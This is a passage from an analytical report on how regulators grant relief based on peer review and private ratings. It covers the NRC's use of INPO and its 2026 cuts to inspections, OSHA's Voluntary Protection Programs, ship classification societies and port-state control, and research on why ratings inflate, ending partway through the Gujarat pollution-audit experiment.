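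The NRC's rules restricted how inspectors could use INPO's evaluations. From August 1990, its resident inspectors, who work full time at a plant, had to read every INPO report on that plant and record that they had done so. They compared INPO's results with the NRC's and checked that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. But they could not keep the report, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. The NRC tightened these rules after a congressional subcommittee complained that it had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports.

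NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. The staff could not name a case in which the NRC had used an INPO evaluation report in its oversight. INPO can warn the NRC directly about a plant, without an inspector acting on the written report, so the shutdown of Peach Bottom is not necessarily an exception.

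GAO did find that the NRC had relied on INPO in two narrower ways. The first involved the NRC's Performance Appraisal Teams, groups of six to ten experienced inspectors who examined how well a plant's managers controlled its work. They visited three plants in 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut the visits to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive than their own. The teams had also been judging how effective INPO was, so the NRC reduced its check on INPO just as it began to rely on INPO's work.

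The NRC later abandoned these inspections for a reason unrelated to INPO. A team that visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984 did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC decided it needed to examine hardware as well as management, and introduced inspections that followed one safety system from design through testing. Two assessors who examine the same things can miss the same problems, so a regulator loses less by dropping an inspection that duplicates a peer review than by dropping one that examines different things.

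The NRC had also withheld safety notices, which warn plants of problems found elsewhere. It issued about 90 a year, but in about 12 cases over two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent out its own report. INPO's reports are confidential, so the warning reached the plants but not the public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

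### Accredited training

The NRC has delegated more in training than in any other area. In 1982 Congress told it to set requirements for training nuclear workers. The NRC issued a policy statement in 1985 endorsing the industry's accreditation programme, which INPO manages. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had called for binding requirements. The NRC issued them in a 1993 rule.

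The rule covers nine groups of workers, from operators to chemistry technicians, and requires each plant to base its training on a systematic analysis of the job. The NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a programme complies, though the rule does not require it. Under separate rules for reactor operators, accreditation can also replace NRC approval of the training programme. According to INPO, every American nuclear plant had accredited training by 2007.

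The NRC kept several controls. It examines each reactor operator before granting a licence, so poor training should show up in the exam results. It can inspect a training programme when it has reason for concern, and its staff may observe the accrediting board's sessions. Most of the board's members come from outside the utilities, which makes delegating to the board easier to defend than delegating to INPO's own evaluators.

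### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC also grades plants itself, without using INPO's grades. Until 2000 its main method was the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, in which NRC staff scored each plant from 1 (best) to 3 in areas such as operations and maintenance. A score of 1 could lead to less inspection. Senior NRC managers also kept a Watch List of troubled plants and a list of superior performers.

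These scores could be badly wrong. *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (Callan, 1997) lists every plant's average scores. Maine Yankee had received the top score for operations in all six of its assessments. Yet a special NRC assessment in 1996 found weak testing, deteriorating equipment, and a failure to question and correct problems, which it linked to pressure to produce cheap power.

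The Reactor Oversight Process replaced the old scores in April 2000. The NRC wanted a method that was more objective and more closely related to risk, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the agency's executive director for operations. The process divides safety into seven "cornerstones", such as preventing the events that start accidents, keeping safety systems ready, and protecting workers from radiation.

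Each cornerstone has two kinds of input. The first is performance indicators, which are figures the plant reports. One counts unplanned automatic or manual shutdowns, called scrams, and a plant leaves the best band if it has more than three in 7,000 hours of reactor operation. The second is inspection findings. When inspectors discover a failing, they first decide whether it is more than minor. If it is, they estimate how much it matters and give it a colour:

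- Green means very low safety significance.
- White means low to moderate significance.
- Yellow means substantial significance.
- Red means high significance.

For many findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the failing raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White begins at an increase of one in a million, Yellow at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000. A broken pump that raised that chance by three in a million would be White. The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to the colours.

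| Column | What typically puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | One or two White inputs | Adds an inspection of the causes and the operator's fixes |
| 3 | One Yellow input, or three White inputs in the same area | Adds a broader inspection of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | A Red input, several Yellow inputs, or serious problems that persist | Sends a large team to examine the whole plant and may issue orders |
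| 5 | Performance the NRC considers unacceptable | Does not allow the plant to operate |

A plant in the first column of the Action Matrix, the best one, avoids additional inspections but still gets the same full baseline as every other plant. For 2025, Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counted 90 of the 95 reactors in the first column and five in the second. The matrix is therefore good at directing inspectors to a plant in trouble, but it doesn't reward a good plant for becoming excellent. A plant with an INPO grade of 1 and a plant with a grade of 3 could both be in the first column and receive the same inspections.

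NRC staff have recommended that a White finding no longer count in the Action Matrix if the operator discovered the problem itself. Operators would then be less likely to move into a worse column for finding their own faults.

### The cuts of 2026

In 2026 the NRC reduced baseline inspections for the whole fleet. King proposed cutting them by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site to 1,245. Part of the cut had already begun in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items in each area instead of the average number.

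| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

King's case rests on the NRC's own data. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent. Since 2020 there have been about half as many scrams a year as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, although part of that drop came from a change in how the NRC rates security failings.

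These figures are good evidence that the fleet has improved, but they do not show how much inspection it now needs. King acknowledges that the staff could not calculate the right number of inspection hours from the trends. He also says that without large teams, inspectors may miss hidden design faults and take longer to notice that a plant is starting to decline.

The NRC's commissioners approved the plan on March 25, with changes set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The staff had wanted to replace the engineering inspections, which took an average of 280 hours a year, with a 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners made it every three years, which the NRC calculates as about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old amount. They also kept a team inspection of how plants correct their own problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but made it smaller and less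 frequent. The NRC's summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, still puts the total cut at 38 percent.

If the NRC bills its inspectors' time at about $300 an hour, 773 fewer hours would save a site about $230,000 a year in fees. The operator's staff would also spend less time preparing for inspectors and answering their questions. Together, these savings are comparable to a modest insurance discount.

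Peer review influenced these cuts only indirectly. Camacho reports that Nieh justified the reduction by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust, and he credits INPO with the fleet's high performance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also lists INPO among the contributors to that performance. But the NRC did not offer larger cuts to plants with better INPO grades. Every plant gets the lighter baseline, including the five in the second column. The relief therefore resembles the flat levy of the Price-Anderson Act, because the fleet earned it together and a careless operator benefits as much as the others.

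The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a failing. Under the new test, a failing generally gets a Green finding only if it had an actual effect, such as making safety equipment inoperable. If it only reduced a safety margin, inspectors will treat it as minor. The operator must still correct it, but it will not normally appear as a finding in a public report. The new threshold will probably reduce the number of Green findings even if the plants do not change. The official who signed for one of the NRC's four regions formally disagreed with the staff's proposal, and the NRC has not published the objection.

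The NRC has led mock attacks on plants to test their guards. It will phase these out by 2028, after which operators will lead the drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

Critics fear that the NRC is giving up an independent check. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN article, cites an NRC employee who said inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, said that years of collusion between government and utility at Fukushima had included self-inspections that overlooked problems. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to Nieh questioning whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms.

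### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

OSHA gives regulatory relief to individual workplaces. It started the Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 for sites whose safety management goes beyond what the law requires. A site applies to join, and OSHA checks whether its managers take responsibility for safety, involve the workers, look for hazards, control them and train people properly. For "Star" status, the highest level, the site's injury rates must also be below the national average for its industry.

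A team then visits the site, reviews its records and interviews workers. The team can include volunteers from other member companies, whom OSHA trains and calls Special Government Employees. The assessment is therefore partly a peer review, although OSHA makes the decision.

OSHA takes an approved site off its list for programmed inspections, which it schedules by targeting dangerous industries or workplaces with many injuries. It still investigates complaints, deaths and serious accidents at member sites. Star sites send OSHA a self-evaluation every year, and a team returns every three to five years. The exemption is worth most in industries that OSHA targets heavily. In other industries, a site might have waited many years for a programmed inspection anyway, so a company may value the public recognition more than the exemption.

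OSHA has said that injuries that keep workers from their normal jobs occur at the average member site at a rate 52 percent below the average for its industry. This is weak evidence that membership prevents injuries, because OSHA selects sites with low rates. Suppose half the factories in an industry have two injuries per 100 workers each year and the other half have six, so the average is four. If OSHA admits only factories from the safer half, its members' injury rate will be 50 percent below average before the programme has had any effect.

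Chance adds to the problem because a site with 50 workers may go three years without an injury through luck rather than safety, and the entry test cannot easily distinguish the two. A better study would compare members' injury rates before and after joining with the rates at similar sites that stayed out. It would also have to check that members had not stopped reporting injuries to protect their status.

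GAO examined the programme in 2009 and found that OSHA had not adequately evaluated whether it worked. A study OSHA commissioned from Gallup had design flaws and a low response rate. Meanwhile, the number of member sites more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

The most serious findings in GAO's 2009 review concerned 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional staff were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether the site should stay in the programme, but the programme's files contained no record that they had done so. OSHA's inspectors had found violations related to some of the deaths, including seven serious violations at one site. Some sites remained members even though they no longer met the programme's standard.

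GAO's findings are much stronger evidence that OSHA was slow to take relief away than that member sites were more dangerous than others. A site had to demonstrate good practice to join, but OSHA did not reliably remove it even after a death with serious violations. Thirty sites is a small share of about 2,000, and showing that member sites were more dangerous would require death rates at similar workplaces outside the programme.

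OSHA created the programme through policy, not a dedicated statute, so it can change the terms without an act of Congress. In 2023 it asked the public how to modernise them.

### Three forms of relief and how to withdraw them

The simplest kind of relief is fewer inspections, while the operator's legal duties stay the same. OSHA's exemption and the NRC's reduced baseline both work this way.

A presumption of compliance goes further, because the regulator accepts another organization's assessment as evidence that the operator has met a rule. For example, the NRC treats accredited training as satisfying its 1993 training rule.

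With delegated approval, a private body's decision takes the place of the regulator's permission. Accreditation of reactor operators' training programmes works this way. Shipping goes further, since many governments let private classification societies issue safety certificates on their behalf.

Reduced inspection is the easiest relief to withdraw from a single operator. The regulator can send an inspector the next week, and the operator keeps every permission it needs to stay open. To withdraw a presumption of compliance, the regulator has to assess the operator's practice itself and may have to defend its conclusion. Delegated approval is the hardest to reverse. If the NRC stopped trusting the accrediting board, its own staff would have to review training at every plant, and the plants' programmes would be unapproved until they finished.

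Even a cut in inspections becomes hard to reverse once the regulator has applied it to a whole industry. The commissioners said that the NRC could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly, but they also told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts resources there from oversight. The plan relies more on resident inspectors, and the NRC reported that seven of their offices fell below 90 percent of full staffing in 2025. The NRC might also be slow to recognise a decline, because fewer inspectors will record fewer of the small failings that can precede a large one. It plans to finish assessing the new programme in December 2028, after which its staff will review the agreement that governs its relationship with INPO.

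## How ship classification feeds into insurance and port inspection

Governments have handed more safety checks to private bodies in shipping than in nuclear power. A classification society is a private organization that writes technical rules for ships and charges owners to check whether their ships meet them. A protection and indemnity (P&I) club is a mutual of shipowners that insures its members' liability to third parties, such as injured sailors or towns whose beaches an oil spill pollutes. Both kinds of organization are more than a century older than INPO, and their expensive failures have left a long record.

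### One ship from survey to insurance

A 14-year-old bulk carrier of 40,000 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) can serve as an example. Before the ship entered service, a classification society approved its design plans and surveyed its construction. *Class societies in a nutshell* (2022), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), describes this sequence. Devanney, who wants a similar system for nuclear plants, estimates the society's charge for this work at about 2 percent of the ship's price.

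The society then issues a class certificate and sends surveyors back every year. A more thorough survey follows about halfway through each five-year cycle, and a full renewal survey at the end. If a surveyor finds corroded steel, the society can impose a "condition of class", a repair that the owner must make by a set date. According to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022), the certificate is not a warranty that the ship is safe or seaworthy.

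ICS Class' *Suspension and reinstatement of class* (2020), one society's procedure, automatically suspends a ship's class when its owner misses an annual or intermediate survey, and the owner can lose the certificate as a result. The owner can have the suspension deleted by proving that the ship was available for survey in time, that events beyond the owner's control intervened, or that the owner paid its debts on time. The last of these suggests that a ship can also lose its class over unpaid fees.

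P&I clubs typically insure a ship only while it stays in class with a society they accept, so an owner whose ship falls out of class can lose the right to claim. Club rules also require the owner to make the repairs the society requires on time and to let the club see the society's records. Clubs also send their own surveyors, especially to older ships whose owners are applying to join and to ships with repeated claims or detentions, and they can make repairs a condition of cover.

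A ship must be in class to be insured, much as NEIL requires INPO membership. A ship is either in class or out of it, with no equivalent of INPO's five grades. The club sets the bulk carrier's premium mainly from the ship's type, size and trade and the owner's past claims.

### How the clubs share a large claim

The twelve clubs of the International Group cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). The clubs compete for members but share large claims. Gard, one of the clubs, sets out the current layers of cover in its circular *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

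| Part of a single claim | Who pays in 2026/27 |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The club that insured the ship |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through their pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further reinsurance policy, the "collective overspill" |

The clubs keep some of the risk in the third layer through a reinsurance company called Hydra. The International Group of P&I Clubs explains that each club has its own ring-fenced account in Hydra. Hydra bears roughly the first $104 million of losses each year in the lowest part of that layer.

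Suppose the bulk carrier causes $60 million of damage. Its club pays the first $10 million alone, and the pool shares the other $50 million. If the twelve clubs split that equally, the ship's own club would pay about $4.2 million more, for a total of $14.2 million. Because each club pays the first $10 million alone, it has a reason to inspect its members' ships carefully. In the nuclear second layer, the operator whose plant had the accident pays only the same share as every other operator.

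The clubs have long divided pool claims unequally, using a formula based on each club's tonnage, its premium income and its own record of claims on the pool. Class is not part of the formula. A club that often passes large claims to the others pays more, whichever societies survey its ships.

The clubs pass the cost of outside reinsurance on to owners at a rate per ton that does not depend on the owner's own record. The 2026/27 rate for dry cargo ships is $0.5751, so the bulk carrier's owner owes about $23,000. The owner of a container ship of the same size owes about $40,900. Gard explains that the Group adjusts the rates according to each ship category's past claims on the reinsurance. This year it raised the container rate by 15 percent and cut the dry cargo rate by 5 percent.

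Shipping can rely on claims because it has many more of them than nuclear power does. The pool's costs still vary a lot from year to year. Wells (2025), in Reinsurance News, quotes the Group on two fairly quiet years followed by two expensive ones. The board of West P&I, another club, noted in late 2025 that by its twentieth month the 2024/25 year had cost the pool more than any earlier year had at that point. Another club's circular, *Renewal 2026/2027*, cites continuing high pool claims as one reason for a 5 percent general premium increase.

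### How port inspectors use a society's record

The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, must make sure the ship complies with international safety treaties. Most flag states delegate at least some of the surveys that check this to "recognized organizations", which are nearly always classification societies. The same society can therefore issue both the class certificate the insurer wants and the statutory certificates the law requires.

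Port states provide a separate check. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), the maritime authorities of Canada and most coastal European countries inspect foreign ships in their ports. In 2025 they made 16,474 inspections and detained the ship in 688 of them (4.18 percent) because of serious faults, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

Inspectors choose ships by risk. Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile* describes a database that recalculates every ship's risk each night and rates it high, standard or low. Five points make a ship high risk. The table compares the points listed in a UK P&I Club presentation with those that will apply from July 2027 under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024).

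| Factor | Existing points | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker, bulk carrier, gas carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag with a poor record | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Society with a low or very low grade | 1 | 1 |
| Company with a low or very low grade | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 1 |
| More than six faults in one inspection | 0 | 1 |
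| More than two environmental faults in one inspection | 0 | 1 |

Under the existing point system, the bulk carrier has two points for its type and one for its age. If its flag adds one more, its total of four makes it a standard risk. Moving to a classification society with a low grade would add a fifth point and make it high risk. Standard-risk ships come due for inspection 10 to 12 months after the last one, and high-risk ships after 5 to 6 months, according to Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*. The owner would therefore face about twice as many inspections because of the society's record with other ships.

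A good classification society can lengthen the time between a ship's port inspections by more than a bad one can shorten it. Low-risk ships are due for inspection only 24 to 36 months after their last one. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* says that to qualify, a ship must have a highly graded, EU-recognised society, a good flag, a well-performing company and few faults of its own. If a ship meets every other condition, its society's move from a medium to a high grade can extend the interval from one year to as much as three.

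This is a stronger form of earned relief than the NRC offers, since an excellent plant gets nothing extra under the Action Matrix. It also requires less trust, because port authorities grade a classification society on how often they detain ships for faults it should have caught, rather than taking its word that a particular ship is sound.

If a society suspends or withdraws a ship's class for safety reasons, the directive requires a port inspection, however recently the last one took place. The owner can also lose its insurance as a result.

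### Changing society to escape repairs

Shipowners pay the classification societies, which compete for their business. Suppose one society tells the bulk carrier's owner to replace $2 million of steel by June. If a rival will survey the ship again and accept a smaller repair, the owner saves money by switching and the strict society loses its fees. The industry calls such switching class hopping or class shopping. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to please the companies that paid them.

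Devanney argues that competition between societies balances itself, because a society that is too strict loses business and insurers stop accepting certificates from one that is too lax. This works only if insurers notice the laxity before a ship breaks up. They did not notice it before the two disasters that did most to change European law. The Erika and the Prestige both had valid certificates from major societies and cover from clubs in the International Group.

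The Erika, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner had moved it from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. RINA surveyed repairs that year and confirmed the ship's class again weeks before it sank. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA of a pollution offence, along with the owner, the manager and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship. Total had done its own vetting of the Erika, so a second private check had also failed.

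RINA argued that it had acted for Malta, the flag state, and shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts. The appeal court held that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the case. France's highest court upheld the convictions in September 2012. It also left RINA liable for damages, because the international treaty on oil spills protects some parties other than the owner, but not if they acted recklessly.

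The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker, sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had surveyed major repairs to the ship in China in 2001 and inspected it again in Dubai six months before it sank. The owner had not switched classification societies at the last minute to avoid a repair, so stricter rules on transfers would probably not have prevented the disaster.

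Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York and lost. The trial court ruled in 2010 that the society owed Spain, as a coastal state, no duty that would support the claim. In August 2012 the appeals court upheld the result on the narrower ground that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness, and left the question of duty open. Within a month of that ruling, a classification society lost a case in another country. Recklessness was central to both decisions, so neither gives victims much help against a society that was merely careless.

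### Rules for transfers and checks on the societies

IACS already had an agreement on transfers when the Erika sank, and it tightened the rules afterwards. EU law now requires the old society to give the new one the ship's complete history, including overdue surveys and repairs. An owner can still change societies, but the new society can issue certificates only after the owner has dealt with everything overdue. Türk Loydu (2024), a Turkish society, lists separate procedures for transfers, suspension for overdue surveys and transparency of class information.

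The societies also undergo audits. IACS's *Members Certificates* lists three documents for each member: a statement that it complies with the association's quality scheme, a certificate under the general quality standard ISO 9001, and a factual statement from an international review body, IQARB. These audits check how a society works, but a society could follow its procedures and still pass a weak ship.

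EU countries can delegate statutory surveys to a classification society only if the European Commission recognizes it. The Commission reassesses each recognized society at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average annual turnover from the work that the law covers, and in serious cases it can withdraw recognition. Under the Commission's proposal in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271* (2023), a ship banned from EU ports for a third time could return after 24 months only if a recognized society had issued its certificates.

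A strong association of raters can shut out competitors. REMPEC's *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)* reports that the rules of the association's twelve members cover more than 90 percent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. The Commission opened a competition case over the association's treatment of non-members. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* sets out the commitments the association made in response, including objective membership criteria and access for other societies to its technical work.

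### The published grades

The Paris MoU publishes a table every year that grades classification societies. For 2023 to 2025, it gave 11 societies a high grade, 18 a medium grade and two a low grade. A residual group labelled "Other" also received a low grade. Inspectors held DNV, a Norwegian society, responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, or about one in 700. They held the Bulgarian Register of Shipping responsible for 11 in 273, or about one in 25.

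The present formula treats a detention rate of 2 percent as acceptable and then allows for chance. A society earns the top grade if its detentions fall below

*N* × 0.02 − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.02 × 0.98),

where *N* is its number of inspections. For RINA's 6,878 inspections the limit is 118. RINA had 25, so it could have had more than four times as many and kept its grade. Like INPO's scale, the table picks out weak performers and says little about differences among the rest.

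Small societies, by contrast, have too few inspections to grade reliably. Intermaritime Certification Services earned a high grade with no detentions in 78 inspections, but a society with a true detention rate of 2 percent would have about a one in five chance of the same record. Paris MoU's *ROs meeting low risk criteria* explains that the existing table leaves out any society with fewer than 60 inspections in three years, so that society's customers cannot qualify as low risk even if their ships are excellent.

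From July 6, 2027, the authorities will grade each society by comparing its detention rate with the average, as Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out. A society will need a below-average rate to be graded high, and a rate at least twice the average will earn a low grade. Small societies will join the table under special criteria.

The societies in the 2023 to 2025 table had 302 detentions in about 74,000 inspections, an average of 0.41 percent. On those numbers, Japan's Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (0.47 percent) and the Polish Register of Shipping (0.54 percent) would both fall from high to medium. The Polish society advertises its current grade in *PRS once again among the highest-ranked recognized organizations in the Paris MoU*. The real results may differ, because inspectors will also stop judging who was responsible for a fault and will instead link it to whichever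 society issued the relevant certificate.

A relative standard prevents every society from earning the top grade, however lenient the inspectors become. A society can also lose its grade when its rivals improve. Losing the grade could cut the longest interval between inspections of its customers' ships from 36 months to 12.

### Did the repairs work?

The evidence that the rules on classification societies improved safety is mixed. According to the 2024 directive, the safety profile of ships calling at EU ports improved over the previous decade. Large oil spills from tankers have also become much rarer since the 1990s, but governments phased out single-hull tankers in the same period, so the decline is hard to attribute to the rules.

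The share of Paris MoU inspections that ended in detention fell from about 3.9 percent in 2016 to 3.0 percent in 2019, then rose to 4.2 percent in 2025. Classification societies bore responsibility in roughly 100 of the 688 detentions in 2025. The Paris MoU reports that faults attributable to societies remain elevated, and it treats this as a measurable decline in the quality of some societies. Inspectors target risky ships, so these figures do not describe the world fleet, and a change in targeting could change the figures.

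None of these numbers measures class shopping directly. A better test would count how often owners switched societies while repairs were overdue, before and after the rules, and then track what happened to those ships. The safest conclusion is that the transfer rules closed an obvious way to avoid repairs and that the tables expose the worst societies.

Some owners avoid the whole system. The Paris MoU warns of false flags, fraudulent certificates and substandard ships that pass through its members' waters without calling at a port. Owners whose ships are never inspected gain nothing from a lighter inspection schedule.

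### Competing societies and a single INPO

A shipowner can choose among the twelve members of IACS and many smaller societies, and most of the rules described above exist to control the effects of that choice. INPO does not need those rules because it is a monopoly, so an American utility cannot escape a harsh evaluation by hiring a gentler evaluator.

Class status is also public, unlike INPO's grades. An insurer, a cargo owner or a port inspector can check whether a ship is in class and look up its inspection record. A surveyor's detailed notes circulate much less widely.

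Insurers in both industries do their own inspections, but the clubs have a particular reason to, because the shipowner chooses the classification society.

The largest difference between ship classification and INPO's ratings is that outsiders can better judge how reliable the classification societies are. Port authorities inspect thousands of ships a year and can count how often each society's certificates prove unreliable. Nobody can make a similar count for INPO, because it has no rival and the plants it rates very rarely have serious accidents.

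## Why ratings inflate when money and regulation depend on them

Port authorities can catch a lenient classification society by counting how many of the ships it approved are later detained. Where failures are too rare to count, a rater can be lenient for years before anyone notices. Two pressures can push its ratings up: the rated company often pays the rater, and a good rating can be worth money to that company whether or not it is accurate. Economists have studied both pressures most closely in credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts.

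### When the label itself is valuable

Many financial rules refer to credit ratings. For example, a rule may allow a pension fund to buy only highly rated bonds, or let a bank hold less capital against them. A highly rated bond is worth more to a buyer under such a rule than an otherwise identical bond without a high rating. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how this affects a rating agency.

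Suppose 100 companies each want to raise $100 by selling a bond. Half the bonds are good and worth $104, and half are bad and worth $94. Investors cannot tell them apart, and the average bond is worth only $99, so without ratings nobody buys. A rating agency can identify the good bonds by spending a total of $100 on research. It rates those 50 highly, investors pay $104 for each, and the agency can charge each issuer up to $4. If it charges the full $4, it collects $200 and keeps $100 after research costs.

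Now suppose a new rule makes any highly rated bond worth more to regulated buyers. The agency can keep doing the research and sell 50 ratings, each worth $4 plus the value of the regulatory advantage. Or it can skip the research and rate all 100 bonds highly. Investors will realise that the ratings carry no information and value each bond at $99, but they will still pay extra for the regulatory advantage. The agency can then charge each of the 100 issuers the value of that advantage minus $1.

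| Regulatory advantage per bond | Agency's profit if it does the research | Agency's profit if it rates every bond highly |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | None, because nobody buys |
| $2 | $200 | $100 |
| $4 | $300 | $300 |
| $6 | $400 | $500 |

Once the advantage passes $4, research is no longer profitable. Investors know that half the bonds are bad and pay accordingly, so the loss comes from funding 50 bad projects, each of which wastes $6.

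Opp and colleagues show this result more generally. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and only helps issuers and investors get around the rules. A smaller advantage still increases the number of highly rated securities, but it can make ratings either more or less informative.

INPO is less exposed to this pressure than a credit-rating agency because it does not collect higher dues for giving a generous grade. The grade is also worth fairly little to a utility, at most about $5 million a year on the South Texas policy, and the NRC gives no extra relief for it. NEIL, which uses the grade to set premiums, loses money if the grade is wrong, whereas a bank that wants a bond for its rating may not care whether the rating is accurate. If a regulator attached large privileges to a grade of 1, utilities would have much more reason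 to press INPO for one.

### Who pays, and who else they could pay

The large credit-rating agencies earn their fees from the issuers they rate. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, describes one camp of reformers that blames these fees for inflated ratings, and another that blames rules requiring a good rating from an officially recognised agency, because those rules protect the big agencies from competition. After reviewing the empirical research, Coffee sides with the first camp.

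*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that credit ratings inflate when an agency's business depends on them. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Even if the investor-paid agency was biased towards harshness, that would not easily explain why the gap grew with the issuer-paid agency's business.

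Competition might discipline a rater or make it more eager to please. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) measures the effect of competition on the two older agencies using Fitch's growing market share, which varied between industries and over time.

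As Fitch gained ground, the older agencies' ratings rose. Their ratings also matched bond yields (the returns investors demand) less closely and predicted defaults less accurately. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not the less accurate predictions. In an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), Becker and Milbourn start from the idea that agencies stay accurate partly to protect their reputations. A good reputation brings in future fees, so it is worth less when a rival takes some of those fees.

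However, Fitch did not enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were already changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to correct for this and found no relation between Fitch's market share and corporate ratings. The evidence on government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient to win business, and tougher regulation of the agencies weakened that incentive.

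Credit ratings are therefore better evidence that raters favour valuable customers than that every new competitor lowers standards. Shipowners shopping among classification societies fits the same pattern.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues changed who hired the rater and observed the results, which none of these earlier studies could do. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required the most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. In the part of the scheme they studied, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

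As safeguards, the scheme already limited a firm to auditing the same plant for three years in a row and let the board ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

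- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, called backchecks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

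Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles from boiler chimneys), while the backchecks found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, as if they had chosen numbers that would satisfy the board without raising suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

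Under the new system, the share of readings falsely reported as compliant fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

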